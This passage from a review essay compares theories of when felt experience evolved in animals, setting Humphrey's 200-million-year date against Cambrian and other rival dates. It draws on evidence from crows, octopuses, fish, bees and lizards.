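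Cleaner wrasses also seem to know when others are watching. They prefer to bite off their clients' mucus, which the clients dislike. The Psychologist's *Are we more like animals than we know?* reports that an audience is enough to change how much a cleaner fish cleans. A fish that recognises its own face and guards its reputation does better on Humphrey's third question than most mammals. That doesn't show that the fish feels anything, because it could match its movements to a reflection and learn what its clients tolerate using cognitive consciousness alone. By the same reasoning, a dog's sense of self is no better evidence of feeling.

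Nicola Clayton, a psychologist at Cambridge, has done the best-known work on the fourth question, about carrying a self through time. In 1998 she and Anthony Dickinson showed that scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. With Christelle Jozet-Alves and others, she later found similar memory in cuttlefish, which kept track of what they had eaten, where, and how long they had to wait before each kind of food was available again. In 2020 Clayton, Jozet-Alves and their colleagues offered crabs to cuttlefish during the day. The cuttlefish ate fewer crabs when shrimps, which they prefer, reliably arrived in the evening than when the shrimps came unpredictably. In a study the next year, cuttlefish would wait between 50 and 130 seconds for better prey while a less attractive meal was in reach.

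Humphrey says that Clayton has also been looking for qualiaphilia in octopuses and doesn't entirely agree with him about what she finds. If he treated the cuttlefish results as memory and planning without feeling, he would have to treat the jays' results the same way, so those results couldn't help to show that jays are sentient.

The fifth question, about understanding others' feelings, is the hardest to test. Bumblebees have recently passed an easier test. In 2025 Fei Peng and colleagues taught bees that one colour meant sugar and another didn't. They let some bees meet a companion that had just had an unexpected drop of sugar. Afterwards, these bees were quicker to try colours between the two they had learned, as if the companion's good mood had spread. But bees, like the mice that catch each other's distress, could do this without imagining themselves in another's place. Few mammals apart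 from apes have passed a stricter test.

### What the crows reported

Hardly anyone now disputes Humphrey's view that birds are conscious. *Corvid Consciousness* describes a field approaching a consensus that all mammals and birds are. Researchers most often cite a 2020 experiment on crows by Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert.

Researchers trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a grey square on a screen. On some trials the square was so faint that a crow saw it about half the time, and on others there was no square. The crow then waited two and a half seconds for a coloured signal. With one colour, it had to move its head for yes and stay still for no, and with the other it had to do the reverse. Because the crow couldn't know during the wait which movement it would need, any brain activity before the signal that matched its answer couldn't be preparation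 for a movement.

The researchers recorded from single nerve cells in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the bird's forebrain with functions similar to those of the frontal cortex in mammals. At first the activity of many cells depended on how bright the square was. Later in the trial, it depended more on what the crow would report. The same faint square led to different activity depending on whether the crow would report seeing it.

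In Humphrey's terms, this is good evidence of cognitive consciousness. The crow kept information about the square in mind and used it to answer a question. The experiment can't show whether seeing the square felt like anything. The blindsight patient TN, who denies having any visual sensations, might well pass the same test.

Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni would draw a stronger conclusion. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025), they propose that having information available for thought builds on felt experience. If so, evidence that the crows had information available for thought is also evidence that they felt something. Humphrey can't use this argument for crows, because it would also apply to octopuses and bees, which he thinks have no felt experience. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues suggest that some fish, octopuses and insects may have plenty of felt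 experience but only limited access to it, the opposite of Humphrey's view.

A more thorough experiment would compare conscious and unconscious processing in the same animal. In *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (Birch, Broom and colleagues, 2022), Andrew Crump starts from an experiment on blinking. People learn to blink at a tone that overlaps with a puff of air to the eye even if they don't notice the connection, but if there is a gap between the tone and the puff, they learn only if they notice it. Crump suggests finding several abilities that depend on awareness in people, then checking whether an animal loses all of them together when a stimulus is too faint for it to report.

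If it did, the animal would very probably be conscious in some way. Humphrey could still call this cognitive consciousness, because the people in the blinking experiments differed in what they knew as well as in what they felt. In the same collection, Victor Lamme brings up blindsight and asks, "What if animals go through life like that all the time?"

### Animals that hurt but don't play

Pain is one of Humphrey's standard examples of a sensation, but none of his five questions is about it. His tests could therefore miss an animal that suffers when injured but never plays.

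Someone with severe depression may lose all interest in music, food and sex and still feel pain, so people can feel pain without seeking out pleasure. Humphrey could reply that he is testing species, not individuals, and that a depressed person built up a self in childhood. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a species needs such a self for its members to feel pain.

Fish behave in ways that suggest pain. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected bee venom or dilute acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout took about three hours to start eating again, compared with about 80 minutes for trout injected with salt water. Some of those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel, and morphine reduced this. Sneddon later found that zebrafish normally prefer a tank with plants to a bare one, but after an injection of acid they moved to the bare one if its water contained a painkiller.

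There is some evidence of moods in reptiles, too. In 2025 researchers at the University of Lincoln taught 15 red-footed tortoises that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another place didn't. They then put bowls between those two places. The tortoises that approached these bowls more readily seemed less anxious when they met new objects or surroundings. Psychologists use such tests to measure optimism and anxiety in rats and people.

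Humphrey can say that all these animals respond to harm without feeling it. But he also has to explain why play is a better guide to feeling than those responses are, and there is another explanation for why mammals and birds play so much. Burghardt points out that play takes energy and time. Warm-blooded animals have the stamina for it, and their parents feed and protect them while they are young. A hatchling lizard tires quickly and has to find its own food from the first day. Differences in how much animals play may therefore roughly match Humphrey's division between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals for reasons unrelated to feeling.

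### Tests that assume the theory

The five questions come from Humphrey's account of what feeling is for. Someone who thinks feeling evolved for a different purpose has no reason to expect these signs. If feeling evolved to help an animal weigh hunger against danger, for example, the evidence would be in how the animal makes such choices. If it is a by-product of a complicated brain, there may be no particular behaviour to look for.

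So Humphrey's opponents can accept that a frog fails his tests but disagree with him about what the failure means. He would make progress if he could show that, in animals everyone accepts as sentient, the behaviour stops when the feeling does. Blindsight offers a way to try this. In Humphrey's experiments, normal monkeys still disliked red light long after they had lost interest in looking at it. If the dislike depends on sensation, monkeys that have lost the visual cortex should no longer care whether a light is red or blue, even if they can still tell the two apart. If they still avoided red, an animal could have strong preferences about sensory stimulation without sensation, and qualiaphilia would be a much weaker sign of sensation.

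Lists of signs have a more general weakness. Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein, also writing in the 2022 collection, distinguish a "cluster" of abilities, which occur together because one mechanism produces them all, from a "clutter" of abilities that merely happen to occur together. They argue that nobody can tell the two apart without some idea of the mechanism. Humphrey proposes a mechanism, the feedback loop, but hasn't shown that it produces any of the five signs.

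### Two verdicts on the octopus

A group led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch looks for evidence of pain, and tries not to depend on any one theory of what feeling is for. It uses eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues apply these criteria to octopuses and their relatives, and say how confident they are that the animals meet each one. They use "sentience" in the narrower sense, for good and bad feelings, but an octopus that feels pain would be sentient in Humphrey's sense too.

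| Criterion | Evidence from octopuses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve endings that detect harm | Severed arms pull away from pinches and acid, but not from a gentle touch | At least high |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | The vertical lobe serves learning and memory | At least high |
| Connections between the two | Indirect evidence only | High |
| Painkillers or similar drugs change the response to harm | A local anaesthetic stops octopuses grooming a wound | High |
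| Weighing harm against reward | They give up attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones | Medium |
| Protecting the injured place | They hold wounds in their beaks and shield them with other arms | Very high |
| Sophisticated learning | They can learn a rule and then learn its reverse | Very high |
| Valuing pain relief when injured | They come to prefer a place where they received an anaesthetic | Medium |

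Schnell and colleagues say in their abstract that octopuses meet seven of the eight criteria, but in their discussion they count six that octopuses meet with high or very high confidence. They consider the evidence strong by either count.

Some of the most striking evidence concerns how animals protect their injuries. Jean Alupay and colleagues crushed part of an arm in several algae octopuses. Every injured animal held the wound in its beak for at least ten minutes, and six hours later three of the five were wrapping neighbouring arms around the injury. Uninjured octopuses did neither. Squid become more sensitive all over after an injury but don't tend the wound, even when they can reach it. Schnell and colleagues therefore have low confidence that squid meet this criterion.

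In 2021 Robyn Crook tested whether octopuses dislike being injured enough to avoid the place where it happened. She let Bock's pygmy octopuses choose between two chambers with different patterns on the walls. She then injected some of them with dilute acid and shut them in the chamber they had preferred. They groomed the injected spot with their beaks, stripping off some skin, and later avoided that chamber. Another group received acid and then, in the other chamber, lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. These octopuses stopped grooming and came to prefer the chamber where they had received the lidocaine. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid didn't change their preferences, with or without lidocaine. Each group had seven or eight animals.

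Schnell and colleagues point out that Crook did not test octopuses that received acid in the first chamber and then salt water, instead of lidocaine, in the second. Those octopuses might also have come to prefer the second chamber, simply because they hadn't been injected with acid there. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that octopuses avoid a place where they were injured, but less convincingly that they value relief.

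Humphrey looks at the same animal and reaches the opposite verdict. He says that octopuses don't enjoy seeking sensations, have no strong sense of themselves as individuals, and neither attribute selves to others nor care about them. The evidence on these points is thinner than on pain, but it isn't all on his side:

- Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating pill bottle in 1999. Two of them repeatedly blew it towards the tank's water inlet, and the current brought it back, rather like someone bouncing a ball.
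- In 2025 Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda hid one of an octopus's arms and stroked it while stroking a fake arm that the octopus could see. When they pinched the fake arm, the octopus flinched, changed colour or fled. People respond similarly to a rubber hand, which suggests that an octopus also has a sense of which body is its own.
- Nautilus' *What It Feels Like to Be an Octopus* mentions an experiment in which octopuses learned to tell individual people apart.
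- *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes octopuses that carry coconut shells to shelter in later, and suggests that this comes close to the "mental time travel" that some researchers take as evidence of consciousness.

In *Sentience*, Humphrey gives more mundane explanations for octopus behaviour that others have called play. Mather (2022) argues for octopus consciousness but gives him some support. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes octopuses as exploring and seeking information for future use, even by playing, which is different from seeking a sensation for its own sake. Also, only two octopuses out of eight showed the behaviour called play. An octopus's sense of which arm is its own, or which keeper brings the food, is some way short of the self that Humphrey has in mind.

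Octopuses may therefore mostly fail Humphrey's tests and mostly pass those of Birch's group. The two sides disagree about whether an animal could do all that Crook's octopuses did without feeling pain, and Humphrey has to say that it could. Some of the behaviour does occur without feeling, and even without the brain's involvement. James Grau and colleagues showed that rats with a severed spinal cord learn to keep a leg raised if lowering it brings a shock, although the shock signals can't reach the brain. Browning, Burn and colleagues (2025), in *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, acknowledge that the evidence isn't definitive, and name Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery among those who interpret it differently. In 2022 Mason and Lavery argued that many supposed signs of pain can't distinguish animals that feel from systems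 that merely respond to harm.

The criteria are also better for identifying animals that may have feelings than for ruling animals out. Schnell and colleagues say they were never confident that any group failed a criterion. When octopuses or their relatives didn't meet one, it was always for lack of positive evidence. That policy is sensible for protecting animals from possible suffering, but it makes it hard to use the criteria to work out which animals lack feeling. Humphrey's tests can clearly rule an animal out, but only if we already accept his view of what feeling is for.

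However, a severed spinal cord doesn't learn to avoid a room or switch its preference to the room where it was treated. People who guard a wound and avoid the place where they got it normally feel pain, and Humphrey still has no example of an equivalent of blindsight for injuries.

If octopuses feel pain, Humphrey's date can't be when feeling first evolved. Octopuses are cold-blooded and mostly solitary, and their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. Either that animal could already feel, or feeling evolved separately in molluscs, without warm blood or a society of selves.

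## Rival dates, from the first vertebrates to gradual origins

Most of Humphrey's rivals think feeling began long before warm-blooded animals existed. Experiences don't fossilise, so each rival picks a marker, a feature of brains or behaviour that seems to go with experience, and works out when the marker appeared.

### Maps in the brain of a fish

To date the origin of consciousness, Todd Feinberg, a neurologist and psychiatrist, and Jon Mallatt, a biologist, look for sensory maps in animals' brains. When two spots of light fall side by side on a fish's retina, they excite neighbouring cells in its optic tectum, so the tectum contains a map of what the fish sees. Brains also map touch by position on the body, sound by pitch, and smells and tastes by their chemistry, though the maps of smell and taste often have no spatial order.

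Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, argue that consciousness requires several levels of maps, rather than a single map, with signals passing both up and down between levels. At the top level, the maps of different senses line up, so that the place where a fish sees a splash matches the place where it hears one. The reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, must also keep the whole system alert. In fish and frogs the top level is the tectum (except for smell, which goes to the forebrain), and in mammals it is the cortex.

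Feinberg and Mallatt propose that an animal experiences its highest maps as "sensory mental images". Their evidence comes mainly from people, whose conscious senses depend on such maps. Damage to the map in the primary visual cortex, V1, takes away normal conscious sight, and they think the simplest explanation is that conscious sight needs the map. This argument supports only the claim that maps are necessary, but to show that a fish feels something, they need maps of this kind to be sufficient.

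All living vertebrates have such maps, including the lamprey, a jawless fish whose brain is probably more like those of the first vertebrates than any other living animal's. The lamprey has eyes with lenses, a fairly large tectum and a small forebrain. Amphioxus, a fish-shaped relative of the vertebrates, has no lens, no tectum and only a simple counterpart to part of the vertebrate forebrain. As a larva it has one eye at the front, made of a few dozen cells, which detects light and shadow but can't form an image. Feinberg and Mallatt conclude that experience began after the ancestors of vertebrates separated from those of amphioxus.

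Feinberg and Mallatt date this to between 560 and 520 million years ago. The earlier limit comes from the oldest body fossils of animals with a left and a right side. The later one comes from *Haikouichthys*, a small jawless fish found in China. It and similar animals from the same rocks had eyes 0.2 to 0.6 millimetres across, at least 20 times as wide as the eye of amphioxus. No trace of a *Haikouichthys* brain survives, so its maps are a guess based on its eyes. In a note, Feinberg and Mallatt concede that the maps could be as recent as the split between lampreys and jawed fish, which they put at 460 million years ago. That would still make feeling more than twice as old as Humphrey says.

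They suspect that sight was the first conscious sense. Many genes used in the retina and lens seem to be older than those used for smell and balance, and in chick embryos, the tissue that will form parts of the nose and inner ear is at first set to become lens. Pain may have come later. Lampreys seem to have only a crude system for detecting injury, while bony fish such as trout have a well-developed one and behave as if they are in pain. If so, animals could have seen consciously for a long time before any felt pain. That doesn't fit easily with Humphrey's account, because he thinks every sensation descends from a way of accepting or rejecting a stimulus.

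Feinberg and Mallatt also describe a second step, between about 350 and 180 million years ago, when the main centre of experience moved from the tectum to the pallium, the part of the forebrain that became the cortex in mammals. This happened mostly separately in the lines leading to mammals and birds, and was complete in mammals about 200 million years ago. They think it made experience richer. Humphrey's date falls in the same period, so he could accept this history of the brain and say that feeling began with the second step.

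### Can a map go unfelt?

Humphrey would answer that maps serve perception. They give an animal information about what is out there and where, and blindsight shows that an animal can have this information without any sensation. Feinberg and Mallatt make this reply easier by comparing their mental images to Gerald Edelman's "primary consciousness". Edelman described this as being "mentally aware of things in the world", which in Humphrey's terms describes perception.

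Feinberg and Mallatt reply that unconscious vision in people is so poor that a frog with nothing better would soon be eaten. Lampreys track prey, migrate long distances and choose streams by their smell. Some males wait beside a mating pair, then wrap themselves around the couple at the right moment and release their own sperm. But Humphrey thinks that a lamprey feels nothing yet sees well, better than the blindsight patient DB. Feinberg and Mallatt admit that fish might rely on elaborate unconscious processes unlike any in humans, and that their theory rules this out only if its main assumption is true.

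The mammalian midbrain is a bigger problem for Feinberg and Mallatt. The mammalian tectum, called the superior colliculus, also has layered, aligned maps of several senses. Yet they locate mammalian consciousness in the cortex and see little evidence of conscious content in the brainstem. By their own account, a mammal probably has layered maps that it doesn't experience. They could reply that the mammalian tectum became simpler when early mammals were nocturnal, or that it lost its old role when the cortex took over. Either way, they still need to explain what a frog's tectum has besides maps.

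They suggest that if the tectum and thalamus work together as the cortex and thalamus do in mammals, signals should pass back and forth between them, and their cells should fire in rhythm. Electrodes in the brains of frogs or young zebrafish could detect this.

Humphrey would want to know whether such a loop included commands for bodily responses. The tectum is a good place to check, because it controls movement as well as mapping the senses. Electrically stimulating one point on a toad's tectum makes the toad turn towards the matching place in its surroundings. The map and the commands for responding to it therefore lie close together in the toad's brain, which is roughly the arrangement Humphrey's theory requires.

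### From one branch to three

In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt wrote about vertebrates and supposed that invertebrates either lacked consciousness or acquired it later. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021), their two criteria for consciousness are detailed maps of several senses and the ability to learn in elaborate ways from rewards and punishments. They find that vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) meet both.

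According to Mallatt and Feinberg, the last common ancestor of these groups had no brain, so consciousness must have evolved three times. They suggest that evolution arrived at similar brains because there may be only a few ways to build a conscious one. They compare this with drilling through rock for oil, where engineers use only two types of bit because hardly anything else works. All three groups have eyes that form images, many levels of processing and large brain regions for memory. Mallatt and Feinberg can't tell whether consciousness began with the first cephalopods or only with the later ancestor of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

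These similarities are weaker evidence of consciousness than they seem. An active animal that hunts by sight needs good eyes, a good memory and a way to combine its senses, whether or not it feels anything. Finding these traits in all three groups shows that the groups solved similar problems, but leaves open whether solving them involved feeling.

Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, adds velvet worms, soft-bodied relatives of the arthropods, and describes three stages:

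1. Single cells that sense but don't feel appeared about 3.5 billion years ago. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims straight when conditions are improving and tumbles in a random new direction when they are getting worse.
2. "Presentient" animals, with simple nervous systems, appeared about 570 million years ago. Feinberg's living examples include nematode worms, sea slugs and amphioxus.
3. Sentient animals appeared between about 560 and 520 million years ago.

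He now holds that pain, hunger and emotion don't need precise maps, so his original marker applies only to experiences of the outside world. For the rest he relies on the brain's complexity, which he judges by how many neurons it has, how specialised they are, how many levels they form and how much the levels interact.

Feinberg suggests that a sentient brain needs roughly 100,000 neurons, and the brain of amphioxus may have about 20,000. But he counts all arthropods as sentient, and in 2012 Alexey Polilov reported that a tiny parasitic wasp, *Megaphragma*, has only about 7,400 neurons. Feinberg could reply that the wasp's neurons are better organised, but he gives no testable threshold for organisation.

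### Learning without limit

The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka borrowed their method from research on the origin of life. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed the features that most scientists think a living thing must have, such as metabolism and a boundary. He then looked for one ability that would show all of them were present, and chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to produce an open-ended variety of descendants.

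Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, do the same for experience. Their list has eight features, including attention, a present that lasts, a sense of self, and perceiving an apple as one thing that is also red, round and fragrant. The ability they choose is unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can:

- tell new things apart by their combination of features;
- learn that the same thing is good in one situation and bad in another;
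- connect a signal with a reward that comes after a gap;
- use what it has learned as a basis for learning something else.

The first ability explains the word "unlimited". If things differ in ten features, each with four possible forms, an animal might have to recognise any of more than a million combinations (4¹⁰).

Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that an animal couldn't learn in this way unless it had all eight features. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020), Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore treat the ability as a marker of the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. The ability marks a kind of brain, so an individual can be conscious without showing it. A newborn baby can feel hungry before it can learn in this way, because it already has the kind of brain that evolved for such learning.

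According to Birch's review of their 2019 book, Ginsburg and Jablonka find the marker in all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopods. They date its first appearance to around the time of the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record. In the book, consciousness is described as the driving force behind the explosion, while in the 2025 paper its effects are one of several factors. Ginsburg and Jablonka had earlier proposed an even older date, linking consciousness to the simpler associative learning of the first worm-like animals. Feinberg and Mallatt objected that sea slugs can also learn by association, and that computers can be programmed to learn. The stricter marker answers the objection about sea slugs, and Jablonka and Ginsburg apply it only to living things, which excludes computers.

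They have also proposed camouflage as a new kind of evidence. A stick insect copies the colour, shape and texture of twigs and leaves, and rocks gently in a breeze. Its ancestors could have evolved such a close resemblance only if predators noticed the whole pattern and ate the worse copies. Camouflage can therefore provide evidence about the minds of the animals it fools, and it sometimes fossilises. But this is evidence of how well predators perceived, and Humphrey thinks they could do that without feeling.

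Humphrey could accept most of this theory, using its marker and date for the origin of cognitive consciousness, and still date feeling to 200 million years ago. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that the brain organisation required for unlimited learning closely matches the global workspace, which Humphrey accepts that frogs have and bumblebees probably have. They concede that there is "some gap" between their description and felt experience, though they consider the description as close as biology can get. A Cambrian date will convince readers who think the eight features are complete, but Humphrey thinks they leave out the felt quality.

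### Choosing what to do next

The philosopher Walter Veit, whose *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* appeared in 2023, wants to start from the lives of the first conscious animals instead of from human minds. He thinks evaluation, the sense that things are good or bad, is at the core of consciousness.

An animal that can feed, flee, fight, mate or rest has to choose, and each choice affects the others. Veit calls the difficulty of choosing "pathological complexity". It grew sharply in the Cambrian, when animals evolved legs, jaws and good eyes and could do many more things. Feelings would have helped by letting an animal compare very different options according to how good or bad they felt. Veit's book includes hypothetical profiles of experience for gastropods (snails and slugs), insects, octopuses and crows, so he takes seriously the possibility that some animals Feinberg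 considers only presentient have experiences.

The main gap in the theory is that comparing options doesn't obviously have to feel like anything. The difficulty of choosing also increases by degrees, so the Cambrian would mark a steep rise rather than a clear beginning. Veit would accept this, since he prefers theories in which consciousness evolved in small steps.

Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, also connect experience with choosing actions, but they start from the midbrain. Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022) that their argument builds on the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who thinks the midbrain can produce experience without a cortex. Part of the midbrain, the superior colliculus, helps model the moving animal in its surroundings. In insects, the central complex seems to do the same job. Barron and Klein infer that if the superior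 colliculus is enough for experience, the central complex is too.

A foraging bee has to balance nectar, pollen, tiredness and predators. Klein and Barron (2025) argue in *Phenomenal interface theory* that her brain must put what she senses, what her body needs and what she remembers into a common framework, which they call a phenomenal interface. The interface estimates a list of values for each possible action instead of a single score. Landing on a flower might be worth 3 for food and −2 for safety, while going home might be worth 0 for food and 1 for safety. A hungry bee and a well-fed one could make different choices from the same numbers.

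To do this, her brain must also separate her own movements from movements in the world. The result is a representation of the world "from here", in which things attract or repel her. Klein and Barron think this representation has the basic structure of subjective experience. They attribute such experience to all vertebrates and some invertebrates, but doubt that the nematode *C. elegans* has it, because the worm's drives seem only to suppress one another. They don't give a date, but since both arthropods and vertebrates existed in the Cambrian, their theory suggests that experience is about as old as Feinberg and Mallatt say.

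Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in such a structure is sufficient for experience. They compare themselves to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how genes are linked on chromosomes before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. But Morgan could check his ideas by counting flies with red or white eyes, and there is no similar way to check whether a bee feels anything.

The claim about the midbrain is also disputed. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) defends the view that people need a cortex to have any experience, and calls the arguments for feelings below the cortex "overreaching". Blindsight is also a problem for the claim. DB's injury was to his cortex, and he denied seeing things that his midbrain could presumably still detect. If the midbrain were enough, he should have had some visual experience. Barron and Klein could agree with Ian Phillips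 that he did, but that it was too faint or strange for him to call it seeing. If Phillips is wrong, blindsight counts more against their theory than against Humphrey's.

Researchers disagree widely about whether insects are conscious. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) notes that some papers treat the question as settled and others say we know nothing about it. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) bring together evidence about emotion, attention, prediction and sleep, but still say there is "no formal certainty".

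### Fever in a lizard

The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed a date between the Cambrian and Humphrey's. He thought consciousness began with the first amniotes, a little over 300 million years ago, which would mean that mammals, birds and reptiles have it but frogs and fish don't.

Part of his evidence was emotional fever. When someone picks up a rat, its temperature rises, apparently because it is upset. Lizards can't make much heat of their own, but Cabanac and his colleagues found that lizards and turtles moved to warmer places after being gently handled, while toads didn't. He also looked for signs of pleasure. In one experiment, young iguanas could stay under a warm lamp with ordinary food or go to a cold corner for lettuce, which they liked better. They went for the lettuce, but less often as the corner got colder. Cabanac believed the iguanas were weighing the pleasure of the taste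 against the discomfort of the cold.

His date depends on frogs and fish lacking these signs, but at least one fish species seems to have them. In 2015 Sonia Rey and colleagues confined zebrafish in a net for 15 minutes, then let them choose between chambers at different temperatures. The confined fish spent more time in warmer water than unconfined fish did, and their body temperature rose by about 2 to 4 °C. If this emotional fever is a sign of feeling, the common ancestor of zebrafish and lizards may have felt things over 400 million years ago. But it may be only a bodily response to stress, in which case it doesn't show that lizards feel anything either.

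Cabanac's date would still fit Humphrey's remark that feeling might go back to a common ancestor of mammals and birds, since that ancestor lived at about the time Cabanac thinks consciousness began.

### No first moment

In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks it may be a mistake to look for a date. He points out that senses, nervous systems and behaviour evolved slowly. If experience is a product of these things, it probably evolved slowly too, with stages at which it was only partly present. If the brain had changed smoothly while experience suddenly switched on, that would look like dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate.

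Godfrey-Smith allows that experience could begin suddenly, but only if the brain itself went through something like a phase transition, as water does when it freezes. Humphrey proposes such a transition when he says that a feedback loop either takes hold or doesn't. The two therefore disagree partly about whether brains go through such a transition, and partly about whether it makes as great a difference as Humphrey thinks. Daniel Dennett also doubted that the difference was so great.

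If experience needs a global workspace or a cortex, it could have developed gradually and still be recent. Godfrey-Smith also doesn't mean to count plants and bacteria as conscious. He remarks that saying height comes in degrees doesn't make more people tall. Experience may not even vary along a single scale, since animals could differ in several ways at once.

Godfrey-Smith's own view of experience makes an early start more plausible. He discusses a daydreaming driver who realises that she has driven a long way without noticing the road. Some theorists conclude that she didn't experience the road, because only one thing at a time can be in consciousness. Godfrey-Smith thinks that the road, the hardness of the seat, her mood and her tiredness all contribute to what it is like to be her, even when she attends to none of them. If so, experience may be more like the overall condition of an animal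 that senses and acts than like a spotlight that only a sophisticated brain could operate.

He admits he could be wrong about the driver, because her attention might be switching quickly between the road and her thoughts without her noticing. Experiments on unconscious perception create a more serious difficulty. If people can see and respond to things without feeling anything, sensing and acting don't guarantee experience. It is also hard to imagine a state halfway between feeling something and feeling nothing, though that may be due more to the limits of our imagination than to anything about early animals.

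The neurobiologist Louis Irwin takes a similar view. In *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* (2020), he reports growing evidence that all vertebrates and even some invertebrates are conscious, in degrees that match the complexity of their brains.

### Different dates for different kinds

Two papers in the 2025 Royal Society issue that includes Humphrey's divide consciousness into kinds and give each its own history. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist, uses three kinds distinguished by the psychologist Endel Tulving:

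- Anoetic consciousness is a vague background feeling, such as the sense that your body is your own. LeDoux suggests that it appeared in early mammals, when the cortex spread into the inner walls of the two halves of the brain.
- Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts and objects. It may have appeared in primates, with new areas at the side of the frontal lobe.
- Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of yourself as someone with a past and a future. It may need a region at the very front of the brain that only humans and other great apes have.

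LeDoux's marker for each kind of consciousness is the brain area that seems to support it in humans. He trusts this marker because people can say what they experience and other animals can't. Since it depends on human reports, he doesn't apply it beyond mammals, where the comparison with humans becomes too uncertain.

LeDoux dates his first kind of consciousness, anoetic consciousness, to roughly the time when Humphrey thinks feeling began. This is only weak support for Humphrey, because LeDoux takes no position on birds and doesn't mention warm blood. He also admits that scientists have hardly studied how the brain produces anoetic consciousness. Jaak Panksepp and Marie Vandekerckhove think that circuits below the cortex are enough for it, in which case it could be much older than mammals.

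In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) also think that the most basic kind of consciousness evolved early, at least in vertebrates, as an alarm. They call it "basic arousal", and it includes pain, hunger and fear without focused attention. If you touch a hot stove, you pull your hand away before it hurts. The pain that follows makes you protect the hand while it heals, and a single burn can teach you to avoid the stove.

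Their other two kinds are general alertness, in which an animal can shift its attention from one thing to another, and reflexive self-consciousness, in which it is aware of its own mental states. Alertness helps with learning and is well established in mice. They treat self-consciousness as a special form of alertness that allows long-term planning. As evidence of it, they cite monkeys that could decline a memory test for a small reward, and did so more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten the answer.

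Newen and Montemayor's evidence for basic arousal includes Merker's descriptions of children born with almost no cortex, who seem to show comfort and distress. They also cite an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated part of the thalamus in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke, reacted to pain and other stimuli, and lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. While awake, they weren't alert enough for tasks that needed attention.

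LeDoux would not accept this as evidence of feeling. He says Merker showed only that such children are awake and responsive, a state LeDoux calls creature consciousness and attributes to every animal. Newen and Montemayor define basic arousal as a sensitivity to pain and pleasure, but "sensitivity" could mean either felt pain or an unfelt reaction to injury. Their early date applies to feeling only if the pain is felt.

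### The dates side by side

| Author | Marker | Date | Animals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey | Seeking sensations, a lasting sense of self and understanding others, with the date taken from warm blood | About 200 million years ago | Mammals and birds |
| Feinberg and Mallatt, 2013 | Layered maps of the senses | 560 to 520 million years ago | All vertebrates |
| Feinberg and Mallatt, later work | Maps, elaborate learning and complex brains | 560 to 520 million years ago, perhaps later in cephalopods | Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, with velvet worms added by Feinberg |
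| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Open-ended associative learning | Cambrian | All vertebrates, many arthropods, some cephalopods |
| Veit | Weighing many competing actions | Cambrian | A wide range, possibly including snails |
| Barron and Klein | A common framework for choosing actions | None given, but their theory suggests the Cambrian | All vertebrates and some invertebrates, including insects |
| Cabanac | Signs of emotion and pleasure | A little over 300 million years ago | Mammals, birds and other reptiles |
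| Godfrey-Smith | No single marker | No sharp beginning | No fixed list |
| LeDoux | Areas of the cortex linked to three kinds of consciousness in humans | Early mammals, then primates, then great apes | Perhaps all mammals, with no claim about other animals |
| Newen and Montemayor | An alarm that protects the body, then focused attention, then awareness of one's own mind | Early vertebrates or before for the first kind, later for the others | At least vertebrates for the first kind, fewer animals for the others |

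Some of these disagreements are about facts researchers could establish. They can test whether more fish show emotional fever, whether snails are capable of open-ended learning, and whether signals pass back and forth between a frog's tectum and its thalamus. Whether people can feel anything without a cortex is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer.

Other disagreements arise because people are dating different things. Fitch and colleagues, who edited the Royal Society issue, let each author choose their own definition of consciousness. Humphrey can accept a Cambrian date for cognitive consciousness, and LeDoux's date for awareness of facts doesn't conflict with an earlier date for pain. Feinberg and Mallatt give separate dates for the beginning of experience and its later enrichment, so someone who uses "consciousness" only for the richer kind could agree with them and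 still choose a date close to Humphrey's.

Humphrey, Feinberg and Mallatt, Ginsburg and Jablonka, and Barron and Klein are all trying to date felt experience, so their main dispute is not about words. Humphrey and Feinberg could agree about every connection in a frog's brain and still disagree about whether the frog feels anything, because they disagree about which features are evidence of feeling. Each date depends on that choice of evidence, which is why critics call such dates circular.

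## Whether consciousness can be dated to a branch, and the cost of a wrong date

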